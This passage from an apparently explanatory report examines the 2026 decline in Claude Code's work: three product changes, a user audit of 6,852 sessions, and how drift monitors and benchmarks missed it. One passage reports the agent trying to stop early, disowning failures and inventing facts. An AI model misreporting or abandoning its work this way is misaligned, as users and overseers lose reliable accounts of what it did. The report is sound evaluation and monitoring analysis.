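The cost is manageable because most of the comparison data already exist. Suppose each test needs about 300 live requests after the change, then 400 results from each record the change should affect. The tester can reuse stored results for the other records. At 10 cents per agent run, testing an agent-only or environment-only change costs about $70, and testing a combined change costs about $110. Testing a changed grader needs no new agent runs, because the grader can mark stored outputs. Testing one change of each kind therefore costs about $250, and testing 86 of each costs about $21,500, plus grading.

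The tester uses the no-change condition to measure the average run length. To estimate it to within about 10%, the tester needs roughly 100 false alarms. With an average run length of 10,000 requests, this takes a million requests, so the tester has to draw most of these streams from stored results. Harmless changes, such as a reworded prompt or an edited record for a product nobody orders, need fresh runs, because stored results can't show how the agent reacts to them.

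Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that the monitor can recognise value drift, because no test condition isolates it. A tester who deletes a routine knows that the agent has lost it. Changing the agent's values is harder, because an agent that reads a note about keeping customers happy above all else may only come to believe that this is the shop's policy, without adopting the value itself.

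## A real decline examined: Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It reads, edits and runs code on a user's computer. It counts as a persistent agent because users return to old sessions and keep standing instructions in a file that it reads at the start of each one. In March 2026, users began to complain that its work had become worse. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

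| Change | In effect | Affected users |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Repeated clearing of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same two models who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and the new Opus 4.7 |

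The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the interface appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, but Anthropic accepted this in exchange for shorter waits. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

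The second change was a programming error. The model's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, including its reasons for each edit. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once when a session resumed after an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper. The error cleared it again on every later turn, leaving only the latest block. The agent kept working without the reasons for its earlier choices, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

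The third change, meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more.

None of the three changed a model's weights, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out. But each altered another part of the agent: its settings, its record of the conversation or its prompt. This account comes from Anthropic, whose own product failed, and outsiders don't have the data to check all of it.

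### The audit of 6,852 session files

Many users suspected that Anthropic was giving them worse service to save computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company confirmed it had lowered the default effort but denied this motive. Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026) says that Anthropic's early statements implied that nothing was wrong.

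The most detailed evidence against that view came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in chipmaker AMD's AI group. According to VentureBeat, Laurenzo posted an analysis of 6,852 session files on GitHub on 2 April. According to the full text, also published in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), Claude wrote the analysis from one user's logs. The logs run from 30 January to 1 April and contain 234,760 tool calls.

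The audit found that the agent had started to edit code without studying it first. It read 6.6 files for every edit until 12 February and 2.0 after 8 March. The share of edits to files that it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. The audit attributed this to shallower reasoning and linked the decline to an update in early March that hid the model's reasoning from users.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the update changed only the display. He named two other changes that could have reduced reasoning: the lower default effort and adaptive thinking, which arrived with Opus 4.6 in early February and lets the model decide how long to reason. Because the default effort and the display changed within days of each other, comparing sessions before and after 8 March can't separate their effects. If Cherny is right, the audit detected a real change in the agent but attributed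 it to the wrong cause.

Cherny also suggested that the hidden reasoning had distorted the analysis, because the stored logs no longer contained it. That objection doesn't apply to February, when the logs still contained all of the reasoning. By the audit's estimate, the reasoning's typical length had already fallen by 67% before the end of that month. The number of files read per edit also fell early, from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, and then more slowly to 2.0 by late March.

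Most of the decline in these logs therefore came before the first of Anthropic's three changes, although InfoQ concludes that the audit's symptoms closely match those changes. Adaptive thinking fits the timing of the decline better, but users who moved to Opus 4.6 also received new weights at that time.

A later reply supports this explanation. After reading five transcripts from another user, Cherny reported that the effort had been high on every request. The model had invented facts on turns where it did no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Anthropic's account of 23 April doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes, so how much it contributed to the decline is still unclear.

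The audit also has weaknesses. In early March, the user went from running one to three sessions at once to running more than five, spread over ten projects, so the March tasks differed from the earlier ones. The audit reports 173 cases after 8 March, and none before, in which a script caught the agent trying to stop early or disown a failure. But the user wrote the script in response to such behaviour, so there may be no earlier cases only because the script didn't exist yet.

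### What the tests missed

Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. The clearing error got past code reviews, automated tests and everyday use inside the company. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it. One suppressed the error in most command-line sessions, even when employees tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

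The length limits had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not report the number of runs or an error margin. The worst result from many evaluations overstates the damage on average, but a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

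An independent tracker was running at the time. A group called Marginlab tested Claude Code every day on 50 programming tasks from a benchmark called SWE-Bench-Pro. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists how far the share of solved tasks had to move to count as significant at the 5% level:

| Period | Runs | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.8 points |
| One week | 350 | 4.8 points |
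| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points |

On 6 April, with both the lower effort and the clearing error in effect, the tracker showed a normal status, as StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*. This was consistent with the complaints, because a ten-point drop would usually go unnoticed on a single day. The clearing error could appear only if a test session sat idle for an hour, which doesn't normally happen in benchmark tasks.

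Some of the evidence for a decline was also weak. On 12 April, the operators of the BridgeBench benchmark announced that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, but the first figure came from six tasks and the second from 30. Paul Calcraft, a researcher quoted by VentureBeat, found that the score on the six shared tasks had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

### Why the causes were hard to separate

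The three changes affected different people at different times. Someone who always set the effort to high never experienced the first. The second was an error that affected people who returned to idle sessions. Willison (2026), a developer with 11 idle sessions open at the time of writing, estimated spending more time in such sessions than in new ones. A developer who finished each task in one sitting would not have encountered the error, so the two could give accurate accounts that contradicted each other.

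Even the end dates are unclear. Anthropic says it restored the higher effort on 7 April, but according to VentureBeat, the changelog for that day lists the change only for business customers and people who pay by usage or through cloud providers. Individual subscribers may have kept the lower setting for longer. If they did not, none of the three changes was in effect between 10 and 16 April, when complaints were still spreading.

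Other changes in the same weeks had similar effects. On 26 March, the day the clearing error went live, Anthropic also announced that subscribers would use up their session limits faster at peak hours. The error used up those limits faster too, because requests without the old reasoning no longer matched the stored copy and so counted for more usage. If a user suddenly ran out of allowance, either change could explain it, and both dated from the same day.

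The length limits arrived together with Opus 4.7, which was better at solving tasks. Brown reports in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* that Opus 4.6 typically solved about 54% of tasks and Opus 4.7 about 65%. Brown sells access to competing models, so these figures need some caution. But if the gain was close to 11 points, a tracker that always used the newest version would have shown an improvement on the day the harmful prompt arrived.

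### The decline of August 2025

An earlier decline came from the software that runs the models on Anthropic's servers. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a notice that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours in late August after an update to this software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* later described three overlapping faults. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, one occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and one sometimes excluded the most probable next word.

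At first, the wrong-server fault affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, too few to move the overall error rate much. But a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so a few people got bad answers repeatedly. The share of affected requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August, after Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed requests. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers from single mistakes.

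A comparison with a frozen copy would distinguish the two episodes. In August 2025, an old version of Claude Code would have sent its requests to the same faulty servers and become worse too. In 2026, the faults were in the product around the model, so an old version with its old settings should have kept working as before.

### A reconstruction: what better records could have shown

Nobody is known to have run the full procedure during the episode. The following reconstruction of what it could have shown is based on Anthropic's account of the causes.

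A fixed set of test tasks could have revealed all three changes, but only if it included the right kinds of tasks. Detecting the clearing error would have required some tasks with a break of more than an hour followed by several more turns. Hard tasks that need long reasoning would have been the most informative about the lower effort. Ordinary programming tasks would have been enough to detect the length limits, given sufficient runs.

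The frozen copy would have needed to include the whole product as it was on 3 March: the program, the system prompt, the effort setting, the rules for keeping old reasoning and the exact model versions. A copy of the weights alone would not have revealed the decline, because the weights didn't change. The copy would also have needed the settings that Anthropic controls remotely, since these can change how an installed version behaves.

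Running this copy on the audit's March tasks would have helped to show whether the agent had got worse, the projects had got harder, or the servers had a fault. Explaining the fall in February would have required another copy, from before adaptive thinking was introduced.

The operator could then have swapped components to find the cause. Two of the changes were active on 1 April, so it could have tested all four combinations of old and new effort settings and old and new clearing rules. On 17 April, it could have run both Opus models with and without the length limits. Testing each line of the prompt separately might not have been enough, because Anthropic says the limits caused the damage in combination with other prompt changes.

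The 3% drop would have required the most runs to detect. Suppose the agent solves 55% of tasks without the length limits and 52% with them. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, the operator needs about 4,300 independent runs of each version. At Marginlab's 50 runs a day, testing the new version alone would take almost three months, but the limits were in effect for four days. For a continuous monitor with an average run length of 10,000, the delay formula gives a similar figure of about 5,100 runs.

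Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed. If one version succeeds and the other fails on 15% of the tasks, about 1,300 tasks are enough. If this happens on 25%, about 2,200 are enough. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 3% means percentage points. If it means a relative fall, from 55% to about 53.4%, the 4,300 runs needed without shared tasks rise to about 14,300.

A company could manage that many runs. In a discussion of the tracker, a co-author of the SWE-bench benchmark recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which gives 1,500 to 3,000 runs a day and would reach 4,300 within three days. However, repeated runs of the same 300 tasks would provide less evidence than the same number of runs on new tasks. In the same discussion, Thariq, of the Claude Code team, confirmed another fault that had lasted from 26 to 28 January.

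### No evidence of changed values

Some of the symptoms could suggest value drift. The audit describes an agent that chose the simplest fix, blamed failures on faults that already existed and asked whether it could stop. An observer might conclude that it had come to value finishing quickly over finishing correctly.

The known changes explain such behaviour even if the agent ranks outcomes as it did before. An agent that reasons less overlooks more, an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning can't follow its own plan, and the length limits were a new instruction. The episode is therefore good evidence that the agent changed, but it provides no evidence that its values did. To show value drift, a tester would have had to restore the old effort level, reasoning history and prompt, then run value probes that made the agent choose between speed and correctness, and nobody has published such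 a test.

The agent's own account could not have settled the matter either. In a note at the end of the audit, Claude writes that it can't tell from the inside whether it is thinking deeply.
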